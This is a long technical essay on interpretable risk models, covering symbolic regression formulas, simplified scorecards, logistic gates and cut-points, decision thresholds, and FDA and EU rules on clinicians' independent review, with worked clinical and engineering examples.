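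| Dataset | Guessing | Full equation | Pruned | Directional rule | Scorecard | Tally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan default | 0.101 | 0.886 | 0.885 (0.85) | 0.642 (0.57) | 0.329 (0.21) | 0.300 (0.20) |
| Account fraud | 0.094 | 0.647 | 0.647 (0.85) | 0.639 (0.83) | 0.333 (0.67) | 0.291 (0.66) |
| Credit default | 0.221 | 0.380 | 0.377 (0.82) | 0.381 (0.74) | 0.303 (0.38) | 0.334 (0.53) |
| Card fraud | 0.002 | 0.677 | 0.675 (0.70) | 0.621 (0.61) | 0.018 (0.26) | 0.017 (0.41) |

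Pruning barely reduced predictive performance, even though it cut the loan equation from 42 variables to about seven. Removing the sizes of the exponents noticeably reduced performance on the loan data but had little effect elsewhere. Performance fell most with the yes-or-no conditions.

A rule that is easier to read can be as accurate as the full equation and still rank people differently. On the credit default data, the directional rule matched the full equation's AUPRC, but their rank agreement was 0.74, so the two put roughly one pair of people in eight in opposite orders. A lender that decides with the full equation and explains its decisions with the directional rule would therefore give some applicants a false reason.

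The fraud model shows how large the change can be. In one of its pruned equations, the customer's sex has an exponent of 0.01, so it barely affects the result. The tally derived from that equation flags a case only if all four of its conditions hold, and one of them is that the customer is of a particular sex, so it never flags anyone of the other sex, however suspicious the rest of their record.

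Lumadjeng and colleagues found that they could often predict how far the directional rule would depart from the original before building it. They first calculate the correlation between the two scores (on a logarithmic scale):

ρ = βᵀΣd / √(βᵀΣβ × dᵀΣd)

Here β lists the fitted exponents, d lists only their signs (with 0 for dropped variables), and Σ holds the covariances of the variables' logarithms. The predicted rank agreement is (2/π) arcsin ρ. For credit default, ρ averaged 0.91, which gives a predicted agreement of 0.73, compared with the observed 0.74. The prediction was much less reliable for account fraud, where the main variables are small counts and many people have tied scores.

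### What the respondents understood

Thirty-six people then assessed the four simplified forms of the loan and account fraud models. On one test of understanding, between 92% and 100% of answers across the forms correctly identified how a given condition affected the prediction. People rated all three rules easier to understand than the pruned equation.

Their preferences differed by profession. The 14 respondents in finance or risk chose the directional rule in 57% of assessments and one of the two point-based forms in 29%. The 20 AI researchers chose a point-based form in 72% and the directional rule in 18%. Few people in either group wanted the pruned equation. These numbers are small, and the finance group's 57% is only 16 of 28 assessments.

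Respondents did not know how accurate any of the forms were. The AI researchers' favourites had an AUPRC about half to two-thirds lower than the pruned equation's, and some of the researchers might have chosen differently if they had known. No respondent saw the 42-variable equation, so the survey does not show how much harder it would have been to understand.

The comprehension test was also fairly easy. Someone can know that a high value raises the risk without being able to work out a score. Respondents could not have scored a real applicant with any of the four forms as presented. The pruned equation was missing its constant, and the rules referred to "high" and "low" values without giving the cutoffs.

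### Explaining an equation in words

Even a short formula can be difficult for an expert in another field to read. A language model can describe it in plain English, but the description may round a constant or omit an interaction between two variables, and a reader who cannot follow the formula has no way to notice.

Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026), in *Evolving Explanations*, tested a way to check such descriptions. One language model explains the formula, and a second tries to turn the explanation back into a formula. A program then compares the two formulas on 200 random inputs. The explanation passes if the largest difference is no more than 2% of the outcome's standard deviation. For a blood pressure with a standard deviation of 15 mmHg, that would be 0.3 mmHg. If it fails, the first model writes a more detailed one. The five levels of detail range from a sentence about the overall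 trend to an account of every term.

The process produced an explanation that passed in 84% of 250 runs. Most passed at the second level, which names each term and the direction of its effect. The pass rate was 100% for a formula with three nodes but only 62% on a dataset where the formulas had 12 to 17, even though that is within Aldeia's rough limit. Both roles used Llama 3 8B, a small model by 2026 standards, and a stronger one would probably do better.

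It is less clear whether the explanations help anyone, because Mayrhuber and colleagues did not test them on people. An explanation usually has to include the formula's constants quite precisely to pass, so it may be little more than the formula written out in words.

The check also compares the explanation only with the formula, so an explanation can pass even when the formula fits the data poorly. On one artificial dataset, PySR's formulas had an R² between 0.12 and 0.30, yet 90% of the explanations passed.

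### Does reading a model help people catch its mistakes?

The best-known argument for readable models comes from 1990s research on pneumonia, which Caruana and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). The researchers trained several models to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One model consisted of readable rules, including one that said asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

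The rule matched the data because hospitals treated pneumonia patients with asthma more aggressively, often in intensive care, so fewer of them died. But a hospital that followed the rule might have sent these patients home without the care that had kept them alive. Reviewers caught the problem because they could read the rule and knew enough medicine to doubt it. The team decided against using a more accurate neural network on patients because it might have learned the same pattern, or others like it, without anyone noticing.

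Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have revealed this mistake, because those patients would have shown the same pattern. Readable models have the advantage that people can find such mistakes by reading them, and this applies to equations as much as to rules.

The pruned loan equation of Lumadjeng and colleagues gives a reader similar things to question. It implies that a higher income makes default more likely, and a credit officer would want to know why. The reason may be innocent. For example, people with higher incomes may take out larger loans and so still owe more after paying back the same amount. Six of the equation's seven variables, including the interest received so far and the time since the last payment, exist only once a loan is under way, so the equation cannot help a lender decide whom to lend to, however accurate it is. Both points would be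 easy to miss among 42 variables.

The pneumonia case shows that reviewers can catch a serious mistake by reading a model, but not how often they do. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues studied a related question in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021). Across several experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model had two variables for some participants and eight for others. Some could see its coefficients, while others saw only its inputs and prediction.

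People who saw the coefficients of the two-variable model were better at predicting its output, so it was more readable in that sense. But they did not follow its advice more closely. And when the model made a large mistake, people who could see the coefficients were worse at noticing and correcting it. For example, the model priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra information overloaded people and distracted them from the apartment's unusual features.

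These participants were members of the public, and doctors or engineers working in their own field might do better. The participants also had to judge one apartment after another with the model in front of them, whereas the pneumonia reviewers examined a model before anyone used it and looked for anything in it that contradicted what they knew. A readable equation may therefore be more useful to the people who approve a model than to a doctor who consults it about a particular patient.

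## Who asks for boundaries, units and agreement with guidelines, and why?

People who use or check a model usually have to do more than understand it. A doctor must decide about one patient, a hospital must choose when an alarm sounds, an engineer must set the point at which a machine shuts down, and a regulator must check whether a developer's claims are true. These duties make it reasonable to ask at what values a model's decision changes, in what units, and how those values compare with accepted ones. They don't show that people do ask, or that any rule requires developers to answer.

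### What each party has to do

Many hospitals treat sepsis under a protocol that aims for a mean arterial pressure of at least 65 mmHg. Suppose a model predicts a 20% risk of death at 66 mmHg for a patient with a lactate of 2 mmol/L, and at 76 mmHg for a patient with a lactate of 4 mmol/L. If a doctor intervenes when the second patient's pressure is 72 mmHg, colleagues may ask why, since that is above the protocol's minimum. The doctor can answer that the model's 20% risk boundary is 76 mmHg at this lactate. To give that answer, the doctor needs the boundary for this patient, in the units on the monitor, and the protocol's number for comparison.

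A hospital that sets an alarm chooses one decision threshold for all patients and has to consider staff workload. If 20 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate, a model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity at a low threshold catches 16 of them and raises 98 false alarms. At a higher threshold, with 60% sensitivity and 97% specificity, it catches 12 and raises about 29. The higher threshold therefore raises about 69 fewer false alarms but misses four more patients. The formula is the same in both cases, and nobody could work out these numbers by reading it, because they depend on the hospital's patients.

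Engineers face a similar choice when they set a trip point, the reading at which a protection system shuts equipment down. Suppose the pressure in a vessel must never exceed 160 bar. The sensor may read 2 bar too low, the pressure can rise by 1 bar per second, and the shutdown takes three seconds, so the engineer must set the trip at 155 bar or lower. An equation that predicts when the vessel will fail supplies only one of these numbers. An engineer who has to show compliance with a design code must instead compare the equation's results with the code's, in the same units and over the range of conditions the code covers.

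A regulator checks claims, such as a developer's claim that a model detects 80% of deteriorating patients. The regulator can use the formula to recompute any output, but also needs patient data to check how many deteriorating patients the model detects.

### The American test of independent review

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software for medical decisions as a medical device unless it meets four conditions, which Congress added to the law in 2016. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's test results or a practice guideline. It must support a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. The fourth condition comes closest to a legal demand for a readable model, because it requires the software to enable that professional "to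 independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

The FDA issued its first final guidance on the conditions on 28 September 2022, according to Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance*. The current version, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from January 2026. At a briefing for industry that March, officials said that the legal conditions had not changed and that the advice on independent review was much the same as before (FDA transcript, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026). The guidance is not binding, and developers may satisfy the condition in other ways.

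For independent review, the FDA recommends that developers:

- state the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for;
- list the inputs and explain how to obtain them and how good the data must be;
- describe in plain language the general method, the data behind it and the results of clinical validation;
- show the professional relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected values.

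A printed formula covers only a small part of this list. It shows which inputs the model uses and exactly how it combines them, but not whose data the developer used, how the model performed in clinical studies, or that this morning's lactate result is missing. A formula isn't plain language either. The FDA also wants recommendations to be based on information whose meaning the professional can be expected to understand. A search program might well produce a term such as lactate × √age, which anyone can calculate but which has no established clinical meaning.

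An example in the FDA's guidance shows why a formula would give a doctor only some of the information needed to judge a recommendation. A program reads a patient's record and latest mammogram report and suggests options for follow-up. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and has stated who should use it and for which patients. The FDA still considers it a device, because the doctor cannot tell exactly which information it uses, which variables influenced the recommendation, or whether the developer validated it on independent data. A printed formula would disclose the inputs and help the doctor see which of them mattered, but it would not show whether the validation was independent or whether the patients in the validation data resembled the doctor's own.

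The FDA considers software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm to be a medical device, even if its entire logic fits on one line, because the decision is urgent. It reasons that a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation in an emergency, and that people under time pressure are more prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion.

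The FDA does not intend to enforce its device requirements on software that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, provided that the software meets the other conditions. The FDA would regulate the same software if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours, even if its equation were just as short.

Whether software counts as a device also depends on the data it uses. A single blood pressure reading counts as medical information, but a stream of readings from a monitor counts as a signal, and software that analyses a signal is a device. Many intensive-care models would therefore be devices. They can still be used, but their developers must meet the requirements for devices, which can include FDA clearance or approval before sale.

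The FDA's guidance partly supports the three questions that Deng and colleagues raise. The FDA wants professionals to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example by matching the patient's data to the criteria in a practice guideline. Instructions for obtaining the inputs would be of little use without units. But the FDA's advice on independent review does not include comparing a model's cut-points with published ones.

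### European duties that do not yet apply

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the providers of "high-risk" systems. These systems include AI for certain sensitive uses, such as assessing people for credit, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. Under the current wording on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, a system must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". A deployer is the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital. The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people.

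The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out the duty of human oversight. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop it.

Neither article requires a provider to publish an equation, but a printed formula would help with interpretation. It would not supply the accuracy figures or a means of stopping the system. It might not help much with automation bias either. In the apartment-price experiments of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who could see a model's coefficients were worse at correcting its large mistakes.

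*Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) points out that few regulations define a sufficient explanation, and most do not specify how to evaluate one. A provider could therefore argue that a formula is sufficient, and a regulator could disagree, with no standard to settle the dispute.

These duties are law but do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Medical devices may escape most of them. The European Commission has proposed moving these devices to Section B of the Act's list of products, in a passage quoted by the Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME, 2026). Machinery has already moved there, so most of the high-risk provisions no longer apply to it directly, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines,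 Introduces New Rules*.

It is also debatable whether a short fitted formula is an "AI system". The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) count learning from labelled examples as an AI technique, and symbolic regression normally learns this way. But the guidelines exclude some simple methods. They mention linear and logistic regression in a passage about speeding up or approximating traditional optimisation, and they exclude systems that perform no better than a basic statistical rule, such as predicting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average.

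The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) argues that the guidelines exclude methods such as logistic regression only in the context of optimisation. It argues that a logistic regression that helps decide who receives public benefits is within the law, although a developer might read the guidelines as excluding every logistic regression. It adds that the guidelines are not binding.

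A formula from symbolic regression probably counts as an AI system, because the Act excludes software whose rules come solely from people, and here a program finds the rule in data. This is least certain for the shortest formulas, which may look just like a traditional regression. But it would be odd if a provider no longer had to report a model's accuracy because the model had been made simple enough for people to read.

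### Principles for developers and a checklist for authors

The FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten joint principles of good machine learning practice for medical devices in 2021 and added principles on transparency in 2024. Neither set is binding. The 2021 principles include keeping training and test data separate, testing under clinically relevant conditions, judging the performance of the clinician and the model together, and giving users clear, essential information. A formula helps with the last of these. The others concern how the developer built and tested the model, which the equation doesn't show, because a developer could arrive at the same equation with careful testing or with none.

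Under TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist from 2024 for papers that report prediction models, authors should provide the full model, for example as a formula or code, in enough detail for other people to calculate predictions for new patients. If the model sorts patients into classes, they should also explain how they chose the thresholds. A printed formula can meet the first requirement only if it is complete. If it takes standardised values, readers also need the mean and standard deviation of every variable to use it on any patient. The rest of the checklist covers matters such as the participants, the handling of missing data, and the model's performance.

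TRIPOD+AI is the most explicit about decision thresholds of the medical documents discussed here, but it asks authors only to justify them, which they could do without referring to any guideline.

### Rules for engineers

In the United States, the law requires boundaries for nuclear reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires each reactor's technical specifications to include the settings of its automatic protective devices. If a setting protects a safety limit, it must ensure that the device corrects the problem before the reactor exceeds that limit. This requirement follows the same reasoning as the pressure-vessel example.

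A formula alone could not satisfy this rule. The operator has to state a setting that staff can check against an instrument, and has to justify the margin between that setting and the limit. A short equation might make the justification easier to follow, but the operator would still need evidence about sensor errors, delays and the equation's accuracy. A reactor operator therefore has to answer two of Deng and colleagues' questions, where the decision changes and in what units. The external standard is the plant's safety limit, and the setting has to stay on the safe side of it rather than match it.

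In the European Union, the rules for an engineering model depend on the product and the model's purpose. Under the AI Act, as amended in 2026, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. This includes an equation used to shut down a pressure vessel before it bursts, but not one used only to make the vessel more efficient. The detailed requirements for machinery will come from separate machinery law, and the European Commission has not yet added its AI provisions to that law.

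### Do clinicians ask these questions?

Deng and colleagues claim that people routinely ask about boundaries, units and guidelines, but they cite roadmaps and guidance as evidence, not a survey. Their examples, such as the glucose values that doctors use to diagnose diabetes, show that medicine relies heavily on cut-points, but not that doctors want a prediction model to state its own cut-points.

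Studies that asked clinicians what they wanted have found a wider range of priorities. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, participants used a model that recommended one of two actions and displayed its score and threshold. More than 87% thought it important to know how much each variable contributed. The model's uncertainty received the most "strongly agree" answers, but its lead over the other top items was not statistically significant. Participants rated an intuition for the mathematics behind the model as significantly less important.

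That result counts somewhat against symbolic regression, whose main product is the mathematics, although a short formula can also show how much each variable contributes, which these participants did want. But a formula normally gives a single number with no indication of how uncertain it is, so its developer would have to calculate and display the uncertainty separately.

*Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models* examined models that warn of deterioration in hospital patients. Clinicians wanted to know how the choice of variables affected performance, including variables the developers had left out. They were also concerned about noisy data and trends. The study notes that Tonekaboni and colleagues had found the same themes in intensive care and emergency departments. It also cites work by Eini-Porat and colleagues in adult and children's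 critical care, where small changes in several vital signs could together signal later problems.

A formula shows which variables are in the model, but not what the developers tried and rejected. A single cut-point also can't capture the trends that interest clinicians. A patient whose blood pressure has fallen from 95 to 68 mmHg in an hour and one who has been stable at 68 all day are both above a cut-point of 65 mmHg, but most clinicians would worry far more about the first. A formula can account for this only if the developer includes the rate of change among its inputs.

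Most of the 19 clinicians surveyed in *Differences in technical and clinical perspectives on AI validation in cancer imaging* chose explainability as the most important factor in whether a model is trustworthy, ahead of large datasets for training and validation. Most preferred the explanation to be a graphical display of the model's features, produced after training. Most also said that they did not know how to analyse a model's errors, so they would depend on someone else for that evidence.

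None of these findings shows clinicians routinely asking for a boundary in physical units or for agreement with a guideline, but they may still care about both. Bedside instruments already report in familiar units, and a doctor who has never seen a standardised value has no reason to ask for its conversion. A questionnaire about explanations in general may also miss needs that arise only when someone has to act. The three questions seem to follow from what clinicians have to do, but the evidence does not show that they matter more to clinicians than uncertainty, trends or validation.

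Clinicians may also say they want things that differ from what helps them. A 2026 review of models for kidney disease, *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, found that no study using explanation methods had validated its explanations thoroughly with clinicians. The studies generally did not test whether the explanations changed decisions, improved accuracy or benefited patients.

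Experts may trust an explanation for the wrong reason. Ramachandram and colleagues describe research by Han and colleagues in which laypeople trusted explanations that accurately represented the model, while experts trusted those that matched what they already knew. A printed formula cannot misrepresent the model, because it is the model. But a specialist may trust a formula that switches at 65 mmHg simply because the number is familiar.

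Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, rank the evidence for an interpretation method in five tiers. The second tier includes presenting results in a format that experts already know, such as an equation. It also includes blinded review, in which experts judge results without knowing which came from the model and which are decoys. In one study of an inherited heart disease, biologists reviewed gene interactions that a model had ranked highly, mixed with middling and random ones. A hospital could test cut-points the same way, by asking specialists to pick out the fitted values from a list that also contains invented ones. Sanchez and Yu also suggest concentrating expert review on cases near the decision boundary, which requires knowing where the boundary is. Their highest tier requires a prospective test, in which people act on what they learned from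 the model and confirm that the outcome improves.

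## Where does the decision change?

Every formula that guides a yes-or-no decision has a decision boundary, but a smooth formula does not show where it is. To find it, someone has to choose a decision threshold and then solve for the measurements at which the formula's output equals that threshold.

### From two harms to a decision threshold

The right threshold depends on how harmful the two mistakes are. Suppose that missing a case does four times as much harm as treating someone needlessly, and call the harm of needless treatment H. If a patient has the condition with probability p, the expected harm is (1 − p) × H with treatment and p × 4H without it. These are equal when 1 − p = 4p, so p = 0.2. A doctor should therefore treat patients whose predicted risk is 20% or more.

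If a missed case is k times as harmful as a needless treatment, the threshold is 1/(1 + k). It is 50% when the two mistakes are equally harmful and 10% when a missed case is nine times as harmful. The calculation assumes the model is well calibrated.

Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, calculate a threshold for ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is cancerous. They estimate that death or severe illness follows 95% of missed cancers, 15% of detected cancers and 5% of needless operations. Detecting 100 cancers therefore prevents death or severe illness in 80 patients, 16 times the number harmed by 100 needless operations. The threshold is 1/(1 + 16), or about 6%.

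Researchers often choose the threshold that produces the fewest errors in their data, which for ADNEX is 31%. That choice treats both mistakes as equally bad. About 41% of the patients in the ADNEX data had cancer, so the reported sensitivity and specificity imply the following for every 1,000 patients:

| Threshold | Missed cancers | Needless operations | Extra deaths or severe illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
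| 6% | 8 | 230 | 18 |
| 31% | 49 | 89 | 44 |

The higher threshold makes 100 fewer mistakes but does more than twice as much harm.

### A boundary that moves from patient to patient

Once the threshold is fixed, the boundary follows from the formula. Take an invented model for the risk of death in intensive care, with lactate in mmol/L and age in years:

log-odds = −6 + 0.8 × lactate + 0.05 × age

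The log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), so a risk of 20% corresponds to ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. Setting the formula equal to −1.39 and solving for lactate gives

lactate = 5.77 − 0.0625 × age.

At age 40 the decision changes at a lactate of about 3.3 mmol/L, and at age 80 it changes at about 0.8. No single lactate cut-point exists, although the formula has only two variables and anyone can follow its arithmetic. The boundary also moves with the decision threshold:

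| Decision threshold | Age 40 | Age 60 | Age 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 | 1.0 | always treat |
| 20% | 3.3 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 3.8 | 2.5 |

This boundary is a straight line because the formula only adds its terms. If a formula contains products or ratios, the boundary usually curves. If risk is high at both low and high body temperatures, the decision for one patient can change at two different temperatures. With 15 variables, the boundary has too many dimensions to draw.

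A computer can still find the boundary for one patient by varying one measurement and holding the others fixed, and a hospital could display that value beside the predicted risk. But the hospital can't give staff one number that applies to every patient.

### Adding a switch to the formula

A search can build something like a switch from familiar primitives. The battery equation that Xie and colleagues found contains an absolute value, which bends the line at 0.0411 Ah. *Composition-Weighted Symbolic Regression for General-Purpose Property Prediction* (2026) adds max and min to the primitives, partly to respect physical limits. For example, a material's band gap (the energy an electron needs before it can conduct) is never negative, and max(0, …) enforces that. A reader can also see that an expression such as max(0, lactate − 2) bends at a lactate of 2. But if both arguments of max are long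 expressions, the reader has to solve an equation to find the bend.

Deng and colleagues instead add a primitive that has a cut-point as one of its constants. Their logistic-gated operators use the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The operators come in two forms:

- hard: σ(a(x − b))
- soft: x × σ(a(x − b))

The constant b is the cut-point, the value of x at which the hard gate's output is one half. The constant a is the steepness. Since σ(z) reaches 0.9 at z = ln 9, or about 2.2, and 0.1 at −2.2, the output climbs from 10% to 90% as x increases by about 4.4/a.

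Suppose b is 2 mmol/L of lactate. With a = 10, the gate rises from 10% to 90% between 1.78 and 2.22 mmol/L, which is close to a switch. With a = 1, the same rise takes 4.4 mmol/L, so the gate is a gentle slope. As a grows without limit, the gate approaches a step from 0 to 1.

The soft gate keeps the size of the measurement. With b = 2 and a = 10, it gives about 5 for a lactate of 5 and about 8 for a lactate of 8, whereas the hard gate gives about 1 for both. "Soft" and "hard" therefore describe what the gate returns, and a hard gate can be quite gradual. In the intensive-care formula that Deng and colleagues print, the gate on lactate has a steepness of 3.83 in standardised values. They describe the result as a sharp jump, but the rise from 10% to 90% spans 1.15 standard deviations (4.4/3.83). For a bell-shaped variable, a band of that width centred on the average contains more than 40%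 of patients.

### Cut-points and decision thresholds

A gate's cut-point applies to one measurement inside the model, but the decision depends on whether the model's output crosses a threshold. The decision changes at the cut-point only if the gate is steep and its effect is large enough to move the output across that threshold.

Suppose the invented model has a gate in place of its smooth lactate term:

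log-odds = −6 + 0.05 × age + 3 × σ(a(lactate − 2))

If the gate is very steep, it adds either 0 or 3. At a decision threshold of 20%, the decision then changes at 2 mmol/L for everyone between about 32 and 92 years old. Younger patients stay below the threshold whatever their lactate, and older patients are always above it. If the hospital raises the threshold to 50%, the gate doesn't change the decision for anyone under 60. A reader would still see "2 mmol/L" in the formula and might assume that a 50-year-old with a lactate of 5 should be treated.

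When the gate is gradual, the decision again changes at different values for different patients. With a = 2 and a decision threshold of 20%, it changes at 3.0 mmol/L for a 40-year-old and 1.3 mmol/L for an 80-year-old, although the printed cut-point, b, is 2.0 mmol/L for both. Anyone using b as a bedside rule therefore also needs to know a, the rest of the formula and the decision threshold.

The two numbers also change for different reasons. Wynants and colleagues recount that American heart associations lowered the risk at which they recommended treatment to prevent cardiovascular disease in 2013, and that a later U.S. Preventive Services Task Force guideline raised it. A hospital can follow such a change without changing its model. Moving a cut-point inside the model changes the predicted risks, so someone has to refit the model and test it again.

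### How the search handles gates

Deng and colleagues use a typed search, which restricts what can go in each position of a formula. The three types are measurements (or expressions built from them), steepnesses (which must be positive), and cut-points (which must lie within three standard deviations of the average). The program therefore can't use a patient's age as a steepness. Mutations can slightly change a gate's two constants without altering the rest of the formula.

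Because a is positive, every gate switches on as its input rises. To add risk when blood pressure is low, a formula needs a negative coefficient, so that risk falls as the gate switches on.

Their system also has gates for combinations of conditions. The "and" gate multiplies two hard gates, so its output is near 1 only if both inputs are high. But in the published definition both inputs share the same a and b, so a rule such as "lactate and creatinine are both high" has to use the same cut-point, in standard deviations, for both variables. To give them different cut-points, the search has to multiply two separate gates.

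The types do not prevent the program from putting one gate inside another, and this makes the intensive-care formula hard to interpret. In the main paper, the formula has a constant, a term for vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and one gate on lactate. But in the supplement, the program's raw output for the same formula has three gates, and none takes lactate as its input. The gate with steepness 3.83 takes the output of another gate, whose own input is 1 divided by vasopressor use. A gate's output is always between 0 and 1, which is above the outer gate's cut-point of −0.03, so the outer gate never switches. Elsewhere, the supplement describes the top intensive-care formula as having no gates. So it isn't clear that the formula switches at any particular lactate level.

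### Why the program tries cut-points one by one

Gradient-based fitting, which adjusts a constant in the direction that reduces the error, works badly for steep gates. Suppose four patients have lactates of 1.2, 1.8, 3.0 and 4.5 mmol/L, and the last two die. A rule predicts death when lactate is above b. If b is 1.5, the rule makes one mistake, because it predicts death for the patient at 1.8. The number of mistakes changes only when b passes a patient's value, so moving b to 1.4 or 1.6 still gives one mistake, and the program has no basis for choosing a direction.

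The error plotted against b looks like a staircase. A steep gate has nearly the same problem, because the slope of the error is close to zero on each stair and very large at the edges. So once the search has found a promising formula, Deng and colleagues fix everything except one gate and try 25 candidate cut-points for it, such as evenly spaced percentiles between the 5th and the 95th. They keep the cut-point with the lowest error and then search for the best steepness. They do the same for the next gate, and repeat until the error stops falling.

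This avoids getting stuck, but the result is less exact than it looks. In the example, every cut-point from 1.8 to 3.0 produces no errors, so the data give no reason to prefer 2.0 to 2.9. The printed value also depends on which candidates the program tried.

It is also doubtful that this step set the cut-points in the raw intensive-care formula. The value −0.02764 appears there five times, three as a cut-point and two as an ordinary constant. Fitting each cut-point separately would be unlikely to give three gates with different inputs the same value to five decimal places. The search more likely copied one constant to several places in the formula.

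### How many gates do the formulas use?

Deng and colleagues counted the gates in the 100 best formulas for each of six datasets. The table gives the medians.

| Dataset | Soft gates | Hard gates |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, one hospital (MIMIC-IV) | 11 | 2 |
| Intensive care, many hospitals (eICU) | 22 | 4.5 |
| US health survey (NHANES) | 14 | 5 |
| Fetal heart monitoring | 2 | 1 |
| Heart disease (Cleveland) | 15 | 0 |
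| Hydraulic machinery | 24 | 5.5 |

The paper's discussion gives different medians for two of these datasets: 10 soft and 4 hard gates for MIMIC-IV, and 12.5 soft gates for NHANES. The supplement matches the table for MIMIC-IV and the discussion for NHANES. In every version, hard-gate searches use far fewer gates than soft-gate searches, which makes their formulas easier to check.

The formulas are still long. Their median size on the three main health datasets was 45 to 60 nodes with hard gates, 36 to 50 without gates, and 72 to 130 with soft gates. All of these are well above Aldeia's rough limit of 10 to 20 nodes for easy reading.

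The hydraulic formulas have the highest median number of hard gates in the table, even though Deng and colleagues describe the hydraulic relationships as predominantly smooth. This counts against their further claim that the search removes gates when the true relationship is smooth. A gate in a formula is therefore weak evidence that anything in the patient or machine switches.

### Splits with a different formula on each side

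The program Brush uses a true step. *Towards symbolic regression for interpretable clinical decision scores* (Aldeia, Romano and colleagues, 2025) describes Brush's split operator, which has a condition and two branches. If the condition's value is above a cut-point, the program evaluates the first branch; otherwise, it evaluates the second. Each branch can be a constant, a formula or another split, and a split can appear anywhere in the expression tree.

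Brush fits a split in three steps:

1. It fits any constants inside the condition.
2. It chooses the cut-point that makes the outcomes within each of the two resulting groups as similar as possible, as measured by their variance.
3. It keeps the condition and cut-point fixed and fits the remaining constants, using for each branch only the cases that reach it.

Suppose five patients have respiratory rates of 14, 16, 18, 24 and 28 breaths a minute and risk scores of 2, 2, 3, 9 and 10. A cut-point between 18 and 24 separates the low scores from the high ones, and the variances within the two groups are 0.22 and 0.25. Moving the cut-point to just below 18 would put the 3 with the 9 and 10 and raise that group's variance to 9.6.

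The second step always returns a cut-point, even if the outcome rises in a straight line. Brush also chooses the cut-point before fitting the branches, so it may not be the best one for the finished formula. The wider search offers some protection, because a split makes a formula more complex and is less likely to survive if it doesn't improve accuracy.

The condition can use a single variable or an expression that the search has evolved. With a single variable, the cut-point is in that variable's units. An evolved expression may separate patients better, but a cut-point on heart rate divided by blood pressure can't be compared directly with a guideline for either measurement.

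For yes-or-no outcomes, Brush applies a logistic function to the whole formula to produce a probability, and users choose the decision threshold separately. One of its published models estimates the probability that a patient is at high risk on the Cardiac Arrest Risk Triage score, which assigns points for respiratory rate, heart rate, diastolic blood pressure and age. As printed, the model gives every patient with a respiratory rate of at least 21 a probability of 73%. Patients who breathe more slowly get 60% if their heart rate is at least 140 and their diastolic pressure is at least 50 mmHg. With a decision threshold of 50%, the model flags both groups. With a threshold of 65%, it flags only the first, so the heart-rate cut-point of 140 no longer triggers an alarm for the second.

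Other methods start from a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. PS-Tree puts a symbolic formula at the end of each branch, so different groups of patients get different formulas. Aldeia and colleagues found that PS-Tree's models were accurate on some tasks but far larger than Brush's.

Fong and Motani, in *Symbolic Regression Enhanced Decision Trees for Classification Tasks*, put the formulas in the decision tree's questions instead. In one of their tests, a point's class depends on whether its two coordinates have the same sign. An ordinary tree needed six end points to separate the classes because each question could involve only one coordinate. Their method needed one question, about an expression that combined both coordinates.

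They argue that simply adding "if-else" to the list of primitives would work poorly, because the search would probably produce many splits that each separate only a few cases from the rest. Their method and Brush both avoid this by calculating a good cut-point for each candidate condition, so evolution doesn't have to find one by chance.

### Should a risk model contain cut-points at all?

Many statisticians object to cut-points inside risk models because risk seldom jumps at a particular value and a cut-point discards information about how far a measurement is from it. In the smooth version of the invented model, a 60-year-old's risk is 19% at a lactate of 1.9 mmol/L, 21% at 2.1 and 99% at 9. A step at 2.0 separates the patients at 1.9 and 2.1, who are almost identical, and treats the patient at 9 the same as the one at 2.1.

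Collins, Ogundimu and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the impact of different approaches for handling continuous predictors*, measured how different ways of handling age and body mass index affect the performance of models of hip fracture risk. They developed the models from the records of women in England, drawing 200 samples at each of several sizes, and tested them on 61,563 women in Scotland. The table gives the average c-index, a version of AUROC for outcomes that occur over time, in the Scottish data.

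| How the model used age and body mass index | 25 fractures in sample | 2,000 fractures in sample |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Five equal groups | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Two groups, split at the median | 0.77 | 0.79 |
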